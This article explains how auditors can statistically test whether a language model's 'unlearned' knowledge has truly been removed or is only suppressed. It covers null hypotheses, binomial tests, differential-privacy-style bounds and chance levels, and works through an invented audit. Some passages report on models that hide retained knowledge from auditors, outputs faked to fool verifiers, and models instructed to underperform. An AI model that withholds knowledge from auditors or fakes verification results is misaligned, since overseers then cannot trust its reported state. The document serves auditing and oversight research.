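# Statistical definitions of successful knowledge recovery from an unlearned model

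## What an unlearning audit tries to find out

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained AI model behave as if it had never been trained on some of its data. The data to be removed is called the forget set, and the data to be kept is called the retain set. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace the idea to privacy regulation, which created a need to remove particular training examples from systems already in use. Copyright disputes and the wish to curb biased or toxic output gave further reasons. AI safety researchers also see unlearning as a possible way to rid language models of knowledge that could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon.

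Training a new model from scratch without the forget set would work, but Lizzo and Heck call this prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. Developers therefore alter the finished model, called the original model, usually with a short round of extra training that makes forget-set answers less likely and is meant to preserve performance on the retain set. The result is the unlearned model. Researchers sometimes also do the full retraining, mostly with small models. This produces a never-trained model, which went through the same training as the original but without the forget set. Papers also call it the retrained, retain, oracle, reference or gold-standard model.

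An audit checks whether the unlearning worked. An inspector can search an ordinary database for the deleted record, but Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing AI Forgetting* that a neural network holds no such record, so the inspector can only gather statistical evidence. They add that operators have a motive to skimp on unlearning, since it reduces a model's accuracy and outsiders cannot see whether anyone did it. They cite Everalbum and Clearview AI as companies that kept personal data after explicit deletion requests.

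### Removal and suppression

An unlearned model may get a question wrong because the fact is no longer in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or because the fact is still there but the model no longer produces it. The first case is called removal and the second is called suppression.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal precisely. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. If unlearning removes this fact, the weights afterwards would be the same had the year been 1949, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible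 to guess.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define unlearning in terms of data rather than facts. Unlearning is exact if it yields the same distribution of models as retraining without the forget set, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within a tolerance. They compare distributions because training involves random draws, so two runs on the same data give different models. A model can meet this definition without meeting Deeb and Roger's. If the founding year also appears somewhere in the retain set, a model retrained without the forget set may well know it. Yoon and colleagues' definition may then allow the unlearned model to know it too, but Deeb and Roger's still requires the year to be removed. An auditor therefore has to find out which definition the developer promised to meet.

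Suppression can be a good aim, since a company may only want its chatbot to refuse certain questions. Yoon and colleagues object only to calling this unlearning. A problem arises when a developer claims to have removed knowledge but tests only whether the model withholds it. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing benchmarks ask a model one question and read one answer. This cannot distinguish a model that has lost a secret from one that retains it but does not reveal it.

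Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on models whose contents were known. Kaleem taught small language models the birth cities of invented people, then unlearned some of them while keeping the lower layers of the network frozen. Those layers still encoded the facts, so the facts were known to be suppressed, not removed. Kaleem then compared these models, person by person, with never-trained models, using the chance that a randomly picked score from one model beats a randomly picked score from the other. A value of 0.5 means no separation. On direct and paraphrased questions the values lay between 0.51 and 0.58, so an auditor who only asked questions would have passed models that still contained every fact. When Kaleem trained the models further on half of the forgotten people and measured the gain on the other half, the values rose to between 0.65 and 0.80. The models were tiny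 by current standards, the facts were single words, and freezing layers is only one way to hide knowledge, but one clear case is enough to show that a wrong answer does not establish removal.

Suppression also showed up as unusually low probabilities for correct answers. A model that never learned where someone was born should not rate the correct city as especially unlikely, but Kaleem's unlearned models gave the correct answer a far lower probability than the never-trained models did. A very low score on the forget set can therefore be a warning sign of suppression.

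Suppression appears to be common among unlearning methods for image classifiers. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang (2026) tested 12 such methods by steering the models' internal features while they ran, and could restore much of the supposedly deleted information for most of the methods.

### Recovery attempts and the rule for success

A recovery attempt is any procedure for bringing back unlearned material. Some attempts train the model further, while others use specially constructed prompts and leave the weights unchanged. Researchers call it relearning when further training makes an unlearned model show forget-set knowledge again. All these attempts assume that a suppressed fact may resurface after a little training or prompting, while a fact removed from the weights can return only if the training data or prompt supplies it.

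Some audit results look clear. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Jakub Łucki and others in which an unlearned model answered 29.9% of a set of biology questions correctly. After further training on just five examples from the retain set, it answered 62.4% correctly, against 64.4% for the original model. Deeb and Roger trained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on held-out facts, which are forget-set facts left out of that training. For knowledge from the models' main training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same treatment. For invented birthdays, added in a later round of training, the figure was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods, which leaves it unclear whether those models kept a little of the knowledge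 or none.

An auditor has to fix the rule for success before seeing the scores, because a single attempt involves many choices. One choice is how to score the answers. Feng and colleagues put the same optimised prompt in front of multiple-choice biology questions and got 53.9% when they took the answer letter with the highest probability, but 26.3% when they checked the text that the model wrote. An auditor who picks the scoring method afterwards can report either number. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates (settings for how large a step each training update takes), checked the accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and kept the best result. This is a sensible way to find the strongest attempt, and they disclose it, but the best of many scores tends to be high even when there is no knowledge to recover.

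Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, want auditors to declare thresholds and a method for handling uncertainty before they judge success. Yu and colleagues fixed all their hypothesis tests before running the evaluation. Kaleem set limits in advance on how much general damage an unlearned model could show, but some methods could not meet them. Kaleem then loosened one limit for a second run and reported the affected models separately, which seems about as sound a way as any to change a limit after seeing results.

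A rule fixed in advance can still be wrong, so it helps to test it on models whose state is already known. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) applied a certificate with fixed thresholds to models that had never been trained on the forget set. Only 1 of 45 passed, because the thresholds were set in the wrong place.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and errors

Most rules for deciding whether an attempt recovered knowledge are statistical tests. The auditor assumes that a statement, called the null hypothesis, is true until the data make it implausible. The null hypothesis is often that there is no effect, which in an audit would mean that the attempt recovered nothing, but an auditor can also start from the opposite assumption.

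Suppose a pupil gets six questions right on a ten-question quiz with four options per question. The null hypothesis is that the pupil is guessing, with a 25% chance of getting each one right. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here it is about 2.0%, the chance that a guesser would get six or more right. With five right, it would be 7.8%.

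The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below a cut-off, commonly 5%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the cut-off is part of a study's design and must not change in light of the data. At 5%, only six or more right answers count as evidence of knowledge.

Two mistakes are possible:

- **A false positive** is the rejection of a null hypothesis that is true. Here it means crediting a guesser with knowledge. In an audit that presumes nothing came back, it means announcing a recovery that did not happen.
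- **A false negative** is the failure to reject a null hypothesis that is false. Here the pupil knows something and the quiz misses it. In the same audit, knowledge came back and the auditor overlooks it, so that a model with private or dangerous material in its weights may pass.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose the pupil knows enough to get each question right half the time. The ten-question quiz, with its bar at six, catches such a pupil only 38% of the time. With forty questions, the bar rises to sixteen and the power to 92%. According to *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, the usual conventions allow a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of a false negative, or 80% power. An auditor doesn't have to adopt these numbers, and if missing a recovery would be much worse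 than a false alarm, it may be better to allow more false positives than false negatives.

In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, written for the American Statistical Association, Wasserstein and Lazar warn that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The 2.0% above therefore describes how guessers score, not the probability that this pupil was guessing. They also warn that p-values become nearly uninterpretable when researchers run several analyses and report only the favorable ones, which is the statistical reason to set the rule first.

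The other common error, which matters even more for unlearning, is to conclude from a large p-value that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland and colleagues explain that the same data may fit many other hypotheses just as well. A pupil with five right answers may be guessing, but the half-informed pupil would also get five on average. Likewise, an audit that finds no significant recovery has not shown that the knowledge is gone.

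### Scores for comparison

A test needs something to test against, and an auditor who has just scored a model after a recovery attempt has several candidates.

The chance level is the score expected from a model with no knowledge of the facts tested, which is 25% on four-option questions if the correct answers are spread evenly across the options. The unlearned model's score before the recovery attempt shows whether the attempt changed anything. The original model's score shows how much there was to recover. Deeb and Roger put the original model through the same attempt and use its score afterward for comparison. This is fairer than using its earlier score because practice with the question format may help any model.

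The never-trained model gives two more scores. Its score before the recovery attempt shows how well it can do using only general knowledge and ruling out wrong answers, which may be better than 25%. After the same attempt, its score also reflects anything the attempt taught it. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen their invented birthdays, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. The best score they got was 31.2%, even though knowing one random birthday doesn't help predict another.

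### An invented audit

In this invented example, an auditor has 400 four-option questions on held-out facts. The original model answers 70% of them correctly and the unlearned model 26%. The auditor makes one recovery attempt on the unlearned model, then applies the same procedure to the original model and a never-trained model. The auditor has no score for the never-trained model from before the procedure.

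| | Before the attempt | After the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% (280 correct) | 72% (288 correct) |
| Unlearned model | 26% (104 correct) | 36% (144 correct) |
| Never-trained model | not measured | 32% (128 correct) |
| Chance level | 25% (100 correct) | 25% (100 correct) |

The unlearned model has gained 10 percentage points and now scores 11 points above chance. A developer defending the unlearning would point out that it is still 36 points below the original model, and only 4 points, or 16 questions, above a model that was never trained on the material. The audit has to decide whether the attempt recovered unlearned knowledge.

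## Which hypothesis the audit starts from

In the invented audit, the unlearned model answers 36% of the questions correctly after the recovery attempt. Before testing whether this is a recovery, the auditor has to choose a null hypothesis, which is the statement to presume true. Weak evidence isn't enough to reject it, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to do so. The literature contains four main candidates for the null hypothesis.

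| Null hypothesis | What it means in the invented audit | Who has to bring the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is absent | The unlearned model's true accuracy is no higher than chance, 25% | Whoever alleges a recovery |
| The knowledge is present | Its true accuracy exceeds that of a model without the knowledge by at least an agreed margin | The developer |
| The unlearned model follows the same distribution as a never-trained one | Over many repetitions of training and unlearning, both kinds of model would show the same spread of scores | Whoever alleges that the unlearning failed |
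| The unlearned model is closer to the never-trained model than to the original | Its true accuracy is nearer to the never-trained model's than to the original's | Whoever alleges that the unlearning failed |

"True accuracy" here means the share of correct answers over an unlimited supply of similar questions. The 400 questions give only an estimate of it.

### Presuming absence or presence

Suppose the auditor has only 40 questions and the unlearned model gets 14 right, or 35%. A model that guesses would get 14 or more right about 10% of the time, so the auditor can't reject the hypothesis that the knowledge is absent at the 5% cut-off. But the auditor can't reject a true accuracy of 35% either, which would be ten points above chance. With the same result, the developer passes if the audit presumes absence and fails if it presumes presence. The presumption also affects the size of the audit,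 because the developer has a reason to pay for more questions only if it has to prove absence.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, put the burden of proof on the party that claims to have unlearned something. They distrust output tests because the provider controls the model's final responses. They showed that outputs can match what a verifier expects without any corresponding change inside the model, and this deception worked about 97% of the time. An auditor who presumes the knowledge is gone and checks only outputs would be easy to fool this way.

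No audit of ordinary size could rule out that a model has kept some knowledge, because even one fact in ten thousand would count. The auditor therefore has to set an equivalence margin in advance and presume that the model knows at least that much.

The right starting hypothesis seems to depend on the consequences of the verdict. If the forget set could help someone make a weapon, it is reasonable to presume that the model still holds the knowledge until the developer shows otherwise. If the verdict leads to a fine, there is a case for presuming deletion instead. Lin and colleagues, whose auditor can impose fines, take successful deletion as the null hypothesis.

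### Absence as zero mutual information

"The knowledge is absent" needs a definition that doesn't depend on one set of questions. Deeb and Roger's condition, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, provides one. Under this condition, the unlearned weights must not depend on whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

Mutual information is measured in bits. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the answer carries one bit. Zero mutual information means that no method of studying the weights can identify the year more than half the time. Identifying it 90% of the time would require the weights to carry at least 0.53 bits about it.

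Deeb and Roger leave out guessable facts because general knowledge already narrows down the answer. For example, a basic sense of history rules out a founding date a million years ago. But some answers are tied to the rest of the training data. If the WHO had been founded in 1848, the history of medicine and diplomacy would be different, so the retain set would differ too, and so would the weights of a model that never saw the date. Such a model would violate the condition even though the unlearning had not failed. If the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, almost everything else could stay the same.

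An auditor can't rerun history with different facts to measure the mutual information directly, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on held-out facts as a stand-in. High accuracy on unguessable facts means the mutual information must be high, but accuracy near chance means only that it is probably low, since another method might still recover the facts. The auditor can therefore use this test to reject the hypothesis that the knowledge is absent, but not to confirm it.

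In the invented audit, some of the facts may be guessable. The never-trained model got 32% after the same attempt, so a score above 25% is not by itself evidence that information from the forget set remains.

### Indistinguishable from a never-trained model

The third candidate in the table avoids this problem by comparing the unlearned model with never-trained ones, whatever those happen to know. Researchers usually allow a small difference between the distributions of the two kinds of model, which they express with two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). Let U be the unlearned model and R the never-trained one. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

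P(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ S) + δ, and
P(R ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(U ∈ S) + δ.

So neither process may be more than e^ε times as likely as the other to produce a given kind of model, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the two processes produce models with the same distribution.

This is also a limit on what any test can do. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, imagine an adversary who receives one model and has to decide where it came from. The null hypothesis is that it is a retrained model, and the alternative is that it is an unlearned one. Let S be the set of models for which the adversary raises the alarm. The false positive rate is then α = P(R ∈ S), and the false negative rate is β = P(U ∉ S). The first inequality above caps the detection rate, 1 − β, at e^ε · α + δ. Applying the second inequality to the models that raise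 no alarm gives 1 − α ≤ e^ε · β + δ. Together,

β ≥ max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)}.

S can be any set of models, including "models that answer at least 144 of the 400 questions after a recovery attempt". The guarantee therefore covers every recovery attempt, including those nobody has invented yet, provided the person making it gets no other information about the forget set.

Suppose that in the invented audit, 5% of never-trained models would reach 144 correct answers after the recovery attempt, and that the developer promised ε = 0.69 and δ = 0. Since e^0.69 is about 2, the promise allows at most 10% of unlearned models to reach 144. An auditor who repeated the whole process many times and saw 60% of unlearned models reach 144 would have shown that the developer broke the promise. But a single unlearned model reaching 144 shows little, because if the promise holds, an unlearned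 model is at most twice as likely to reach 144 as a never-trained one. The auditor in the example has only one model of each kind, so can't estimate either percentage.

The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. With a false positive rate of 5% and δ = 0, the highest detection rate that it permits is:

| ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.69 | 10% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 95% |
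| 5 | 99.4% |

These are upper limits, and a real test may do much worse. Lin and colleagues base their model of regulation on the assumption that an auditor can reach the limit β = e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α). With a 5% false positive rate and δ close to zero, this would mean detecting 52% of failures at ε = 0.69, but the other limit allows only 10%. Under the same conditions, their assumption overstates how many failures the auditor can detect whenever ε is below about 2.9.

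The meaning of ε also varies between definitions. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues prefer to require that telling U from R be at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres lie ε standard deviations apart. This definition suits methods that add random noise to models with many parameters. It permits a detection rate of 17% at ε = 0.69, compared with 10% under the definition above at the same false positive rate.

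Comparing whole distributions of language models would be infeasible. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes a workable version, in which the auditor chooses a "readout function" that turns each model into a number, such as its accuracy or the number of training rounds it needs to relearn the forget set, and compares only those numbers. A difference in one readout refutes indistinguishability, but a match doesn't rule out differences in other readouts.

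### A lower bound from correct guesses

An auditor who can rerun the training may be able to show that ε exceeds a certain value. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, do this with a guessing game. They divide a pool of data into batches. In each run they choose half of the batches at random, train a model on these and the retain set, and then unlearn those batches. If the unlearning works, the final model should look much the same whichever half they chose. The auditor examines the model and guesses which batches were used in training, but may abstain when unsure.

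In the simplest case, one of two batches was included in training, and the auditor guesses which. Each of the two possible unlearned models is within ε of the same never-trained model, so they are within 2ε of each other, and the odds of a correct guess are at most e^(2ε) to 1. If the auditor's true success rate is 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, so e^(2ε) must be at least 9 and ε at least 1.1. If the 90% comes from only 100 runs, the auditor has to allow for luck, and the lower bound on ε falls to about 0.8. Sarmasarkar and colleagues generalise this to many batches. Their null hypothesis is that ε is no larger than the bound they report, and they keep the chance of wrongly rejecting it at or below 5%.

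In tests on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of labelled images, the bound stayed near zero for one unlearning method with a mathematical guarantee. Methods without a guarantee did much worse, and simply continuing to train on the retain set gave a bound of about 80. The highest value, 142.5, came from a method whose guarantee assumes a simpler kind of model than the neural network tested. These bounds concern the removal of thousands of images at once, so they don't mean that the auditor could identify any single image with near certainty.

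A bound near zero is weak evidence of good unlearning. The method with the near-zero bound got it even at settings where its guarantee was only ε = 100,000, which is effectively no protection. The method may do far better than its guarantee, or the auditor's guesses may have been too poor to detect the difference. The audit also requires dozens of complete training runs, with control over what goes into each, and the main results assume δ = 0. It tests an unlearning method and can't be applied to a single finished model.

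### Retrained models that fail the test

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, object that a model can differ from a particular model trained without the forget set and still have unlearned. A developer could retrain without the forget set using more or fewer steps, or larger or smaller batches, and each choice gives a different distribution of models.

They checked this with a small image classifier that had to forget ten images. They retrained it from scratch without those images, then repeated the retraining once with half as many steps and once with a different batch size. With ε = 0, three of their four statistical tests rejected both variants every time. With ε = 0.1, the only test available still rejected the half-length retraining every time and the different batch size 40% of the time. It never rejected a cruder method that just trains the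 model on random labels for the forgotten images, so that method did better by this standard than real retraining.

Using several models that were never trained on the data to be forgotten only partly answers the objection. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten such models, measured how much their internal representations differ from one another, and checked whether an unlearned model falls outside that range. Their verdicts are "detected", "inconclusive" and "no signature", and they state that "no signature" does not certify forgetting. But the ten models differ only in their random draws, so a harmless difference in procedure could still put an unlearned model outside the range.

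For language models, the order of training adds to the problem. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned one of the datasets in the same way each time. The results diverged, and unlearning was usually slowest when the forget set had come last. They also prove, for a simple linear model, that the gap between two such models grows exponentially if the unlearning method uses only the forget set, so at most one of the two can stay close to a given retrained model. Comparing each model with a counterpart trained in the same order without the forget set helps if the unlearning is brief, but two such counterparts stay a fixed distance apart while the gap between the unlearned models in the proof keeps growing. For methods that use only the forget set, the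 null hypothesis of equal distributions may therefore be false before the audit begins, and a test with a large enough sample will reject it whether or not any knowledge remains.

Ribero and colleagues suggest two replacements. One is a composite null, which is a null hypothesis that covers many possibilities. Under this null, the unlearned model follows the same distribution as a model retrained without the forget set by some procedure. To reject it, an auditor has to rule out every such procedure, and Ribero and colleagues say that nobody has a practical test for this yet. The set of procedures would also need limits, because if it included no training at all, a developer could pass the audit by submitting an untrained network.

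Sarmasarkar and colleagues' guessing game comes close to such a test. It compares unlearned models with one another, and its logic holds for any reference procedure that uses only the retain set, so choosing the wrong batch size for retraining can't explain a large bound.

The other replacement is a relative null, which Ribero and colleagues could test. It presumes that the unlearned model is at least as close to the retrained model as to the original:

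distance(unlearned, retrained) ≤ distance(unlearned, original).

The test compares samples from all three kinds of model. It never rejected the two retrained variants and always rejected three of the four shortcut methods. The random-label method passed again. Ribero and colleagues used deliberately simple versions of these methods, so the results are not a ranking of the methods.

The relative null solves the problem of harmless differences, but it is lenient. In the invented audit, the original model scores 72% after the attempt and the never-trained model 32%, so the midpoint is 52%. An unlearned model could answer 80 more questions correctly than the never-trained one and still satisfy the null on this measure. The audited model scores 36%, so it passes easily. This standard may be good enough for comparing unlearning methods, but it is a poor one for dangerous knowledge, where half of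 the original advantage could be enough to do harm.

Damaged models pose another difficulty. Yong and colleagues scored how similar each model's representations of the forget set were to those of the retrained models, with 1 as a perfect match. A fresh retrained model scored 0.80 and the original scored 0.58. One unlearning method scored 0.52, so it had moved the model further from the retrained ones. Another scored 0.02 and had wrecked the model's performance on the retain set. When a model is that far from both the original and the retrained models, which of them it is nearer to has little to do with what it knows.

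Two fixed limits would be stricter than one comparison. In *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, Pandey and Kulkarni (2026) use two such limits to choose which training data to delete. They set a minimum for how easily the edited data can be told apart from the unwanted material, and a maximum for how easily it can be told apart from the wanted material. An auditor could set similar limits for models, though someone would have to justify both numbers.

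### Influence of records and knowledge of facts

In the table, the hypotheses of absence and presence concern whether knowledge of a fact remains in the model, while the comparisons with a never-trained model concern whether the influence of particular training records remains. Unlearning can remove the knowledge and leave the influence, or the reverse.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) describe a case where models still had knowledge after the records containing it were removed from the training data. They trained language models, collected passages that the models could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these survived in the data as near-duplicates or shorter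 fragments, and others were predictable patterns such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Failed unlearning can't explain the 40%, because the new models had never been trained on the deleted copies.

Yoon and colleagues describe a case where the opposite can happen. A developer trains a model on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems and later has to remove them. Even if nobody can recover the answers to those problems afterwards, the model may still be better at mathematics in general because it was trained on the solutions. It would then lack the specific knowledge but keep the influence of the records. If the developer promised to match retraining, the model is allowed to keep that skill only if a model retrained without the solutions would have it too.

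Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose using "untraining" for removing the influence of the examples in the forget set, and "unlearning", in their narrower sense, for removing the whole concept that those examples represent. Suppose the forget set contains two pictures of circles and the training data contains many more. A model retrained without the two will still recognise circles, so untraining should preserve that ability. Unlearning circles would mean matching a model that never saw any. If the model hadn't memorised the two pictures, untraining them should leave it unchanged.

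The starting hypothesis also affects the choice of test. A membership inference attack tests whether a given record was in the training data. Deeb and Roger note that it doesn't measure knowledge of a fact. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that it can be misleading, because it may detect no trace of the forget set while the model retains knowledge of the subject from other examples.

The meaning of "never-trained" depends on whether the goal is untraining or removing a concept. The comparison model for untraining omits only the forget set, while the one for a concept has to omit every example of that concept. The developer of a large language model may not know where all those examples are. Xu and colleagues point out that a fact may come from unknown records, and Triantafillou and colleagues add that some forget sets may never have been in the training data. The auditor then can't build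 the right comparison model, and so can't use either of the two hypotheses that depend on one.

Suppose the retain set in the invented audit happens to mention some of the facts. A model that knew roughly 37 of the 400 facts and guessed the rest would score 32%, the same as the never-trained model. If the developer promised to remove the influence of the records, the target is 32%, and the unlearned model is 4 points above it. If the developer promised to remove the facts themselves, the unlearned model shouldn't know those 37 either, so the target is 25%, and the model is 11 points above it.

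## Accuracy above chance

Under the simplest audit rule, knowledge has come back if the model answers more questions correctly than guessing can explain, allowing for sampling error. The starting assumption is that the knowledge is absent, which in the invented example means a true accuracy of at most 25%.

### The binomial test

Suppose a guesser has probability p of getting each of n questions right, and each guess is independent of the others. The probability of getting at least k right is

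P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. This is the p-value of a model that got k right. The bar for a recovery is the smallest k whose p-value is at most 5%. For 400 questions and p = 0.25, it is 115 correct answers, or 28.75%.

| Result in the invented audit | Correct answers | Probability that a guesser does at least as well |
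|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model before the attempt | 104 (26%) | 34% |
| The bar | 115 (28.75%) | 4.9% |
| Never-trained model after the attempt | 128 (32%) | 0.1% |
| Unlearned model after the attempt | 144 (36%) | less than 0.0001% |

The unlearned model was below the threshold before the recovery attempt and is far above it afterwards. But the model never trained on the forget set also passes, so an auditor who relied on this test would wrongly report that the attempt had recovered the forget set from that model.

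The threshold depends on the number of questions, because luck affects accuracy more in small samples. It is 40% with 40 questions and 25.7% with 10,000, so in a very large audit, an excess of less than one percentage point over chance can be enough. *From pronounced to imagined*, a study of decoding speech from brain recordings, uses the same formula and puts the threshold at 58.75% for 80 trials with two possible words, where chance is 50%.

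The test also assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. For example, Feng and colleagues wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 fictitious authors in TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark. Suppose the 400 questions in the invented audit were also in groups of ten, and that a model always got all ten right or all ten wrong. The audit would then have only 40 independent results, and the bar would be 40%, above the unlearned model's 36%. Real questions are unlikely to be so closely linked, but even a weaker link makes the bar of 115 too low.

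### Guessing better than one in four

A language model that always gives its most probable answer doesn't select at random. Its accuracy depends on how often that answer happens to be correct, which may be more than one time in four.

A model can score above chance without knowledge because of the order of the options. If C were the right answer to 140 of the 400 questions, a model that always chose C would score 35%. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to do badly on ten-option questions. One of them, Llama-3-8B, began to choose E or F 58% of the time. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points despite the instruction. A recovery attempt could also change which letter a model prefers, and so raise its score without restoring any knowledge. The auditor can prevent this by shuffling the options of each question at random.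 A model that chooses only by position then averages 25%, whichever position it prefers.

Shuffling the options doesn't help if their wording gives the answer away. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, examined WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions that researchers use as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% right. Three language models given the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on the same 405 questions, whereas three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20.

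Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark with four options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. Blind guessing would give 25% and 10%. A language model wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which seems to have made the right ones easier to spot.

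An options-only score isn't the chance level, because a model that also sees the question may not use the cues in the options, and because the score may reflect real knowledge. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, give an example in which a model could choose "soda can" because it is the only drink on the list, or because it has inferred that the question is about recycling. They therefore ask models to guess the missing question as well, and count a shortcut only if the models pick the right option but guess the wrong question. An unlearned model that still holds the forget set could infer the question from the options and answer it from memory. An auditor who used that model's options-only score as the chance level would set it too high and could miss a recovery.

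General knowledge also raises the score. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. These models are close to never-trained ones, although a filter can miss some documents. They scored 40% and 41% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 53% for a model trained on unfiltered data. They still scored 34% and 35% without the 405 questions that the other models had answered from the options alone. The binomial test's threshold for the remaining 868 questions is 27.5%, so a test against 25% would wrongly indicate that both models had learned the material. Their scores fell to about chance only when the researchers stopped showing the options together and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer on its own.

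The chance level may also rise during the recovery attempt. Chandak and colleagues' small model scored 23% on the options of MMLU-Pro before they trained it on options, and 41% afterwards. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on some of their questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions improved significantly, though its earlier training could not have covered these authors. A chance level measured before the attempt may therefore be too low for judging the score afterwards.

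In the invented audit, an error of five percentage points in the chance level is enough to change the verdict:

| True chance level | Bar | Unlearned model (144 correct) | Never-trained model (128 correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 115 | passes the bar | passes the bar |
| 30% | 136 | passes the bar | falls short |
| 35% | 157 | falls short | falls short |

The filtered models show that errors of this size are realistic. An auditor can reduce the error by shuffling the options, dropping questions that models can answer from the options alone, and choosing facts that are hard to guess. The most direct way to estimate the error is to run the same recovery attempt on a model that was never trained on those facts.

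### Scores below chance

Psychologists use scores below chance to detect people who pretend to have lost their memory. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half of two-option questions right. Someone who gets far fewer right probably recognises the correct answers and avoids them.

A guesser in the invented audit would get 85 or fewer answers right less than 5% of the time. If the options were shuffled, an unlearned model that scored well below 85 would still contain information about the answers, because anyone could use its choices to rule out wrong options, and so it would fail Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. An auditor who wants to catch unusually low scores as well as high ones can allow a 2.5% false positive rate in each direction and reject the null hypothesis at 82 or fewer correct answers or at 118 or more.

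Looking for scores below chance is not a reliable way to catch a model that is withholding what it knows. Cacioli tested the three models in four subjects, with 500 questions in each. When the models were told to underperform, their lowest score in any subject was 15.6%, above the 10% expected by chance. When told to pick the least likely answer, two of the models mostly scored below chance, in one case 2.4%. Those two models could avoid correct answers, but a general instruction to do badly didn't make them do so. All three models were small, and larger ones may respond differently to such an instruction.

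A score above 25% can still be suspiciously low. The unlearned model in Łucki's experiment scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio before further training, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 40%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the unlearned model did worse than a model without the knowledge would. That could be a sign of suppression or general damage.

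### Answers without options

If the model has to write its own answer, the chance level can't be calculated from a list of options. It is practically zero for a random eight-digit number but higher for a birth city, because a model that always names the same large city will sometimes be right. If 24 of the 400 people in an audit were born in London, always answering "London" would score 6%, and a model would need 33 correct answers to count as above chance. A model might also score above 6% by inferring something from people's names, without knowing who they are.

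A score of 26% would be unremarkable with four options, but strong evidence of knowledge if the model had to name the city itself.

Partial credit makes the chance level harder to find. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an unlearning benchmark, scores written answers by how many words they share, in the same order, with the correct answer. If the correct answer is "the party's new treasurer", then "the party's new leader" gets a high score despite being wrong. A model with no knowledge will therefore score above zero, by an amount that depends on the questions. The binomial test doesn't apply, since it requires answers that are either right or wrong. Lee and colleagues instead say that an unlearned model should score about the same as a retrained one.

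Chandak and colleagues grade written answers as right or wrong by having a second language model check whether they match the correct answer. On a set of mathematics problems, even a small checking model had an agreement score of 0.97 with an exact rule-based check, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Multiple choice scored only 0.26, mostly because it gave models credit for problems they could not solve unaided. Requiring written answers removes the cues in the options, but it may also miss facts that a model can recognise but not produce. An auditor looking for dangerous knowledge might want to use both formats.

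### Checking the chance level of a membership score

Chance levels also matter when an auditor tests for the influence of records rather than knowledge of facts. A membership inference attack gives every record a score, and the auditor compares the scores of forget-set records with those of records the model never trained on. The usual summary is the measure Kaleem used to compare models, on which 0.5 means the scores don't separate the two groups. Many evaluations treat a value near 0.5 as evidence of forgetting.

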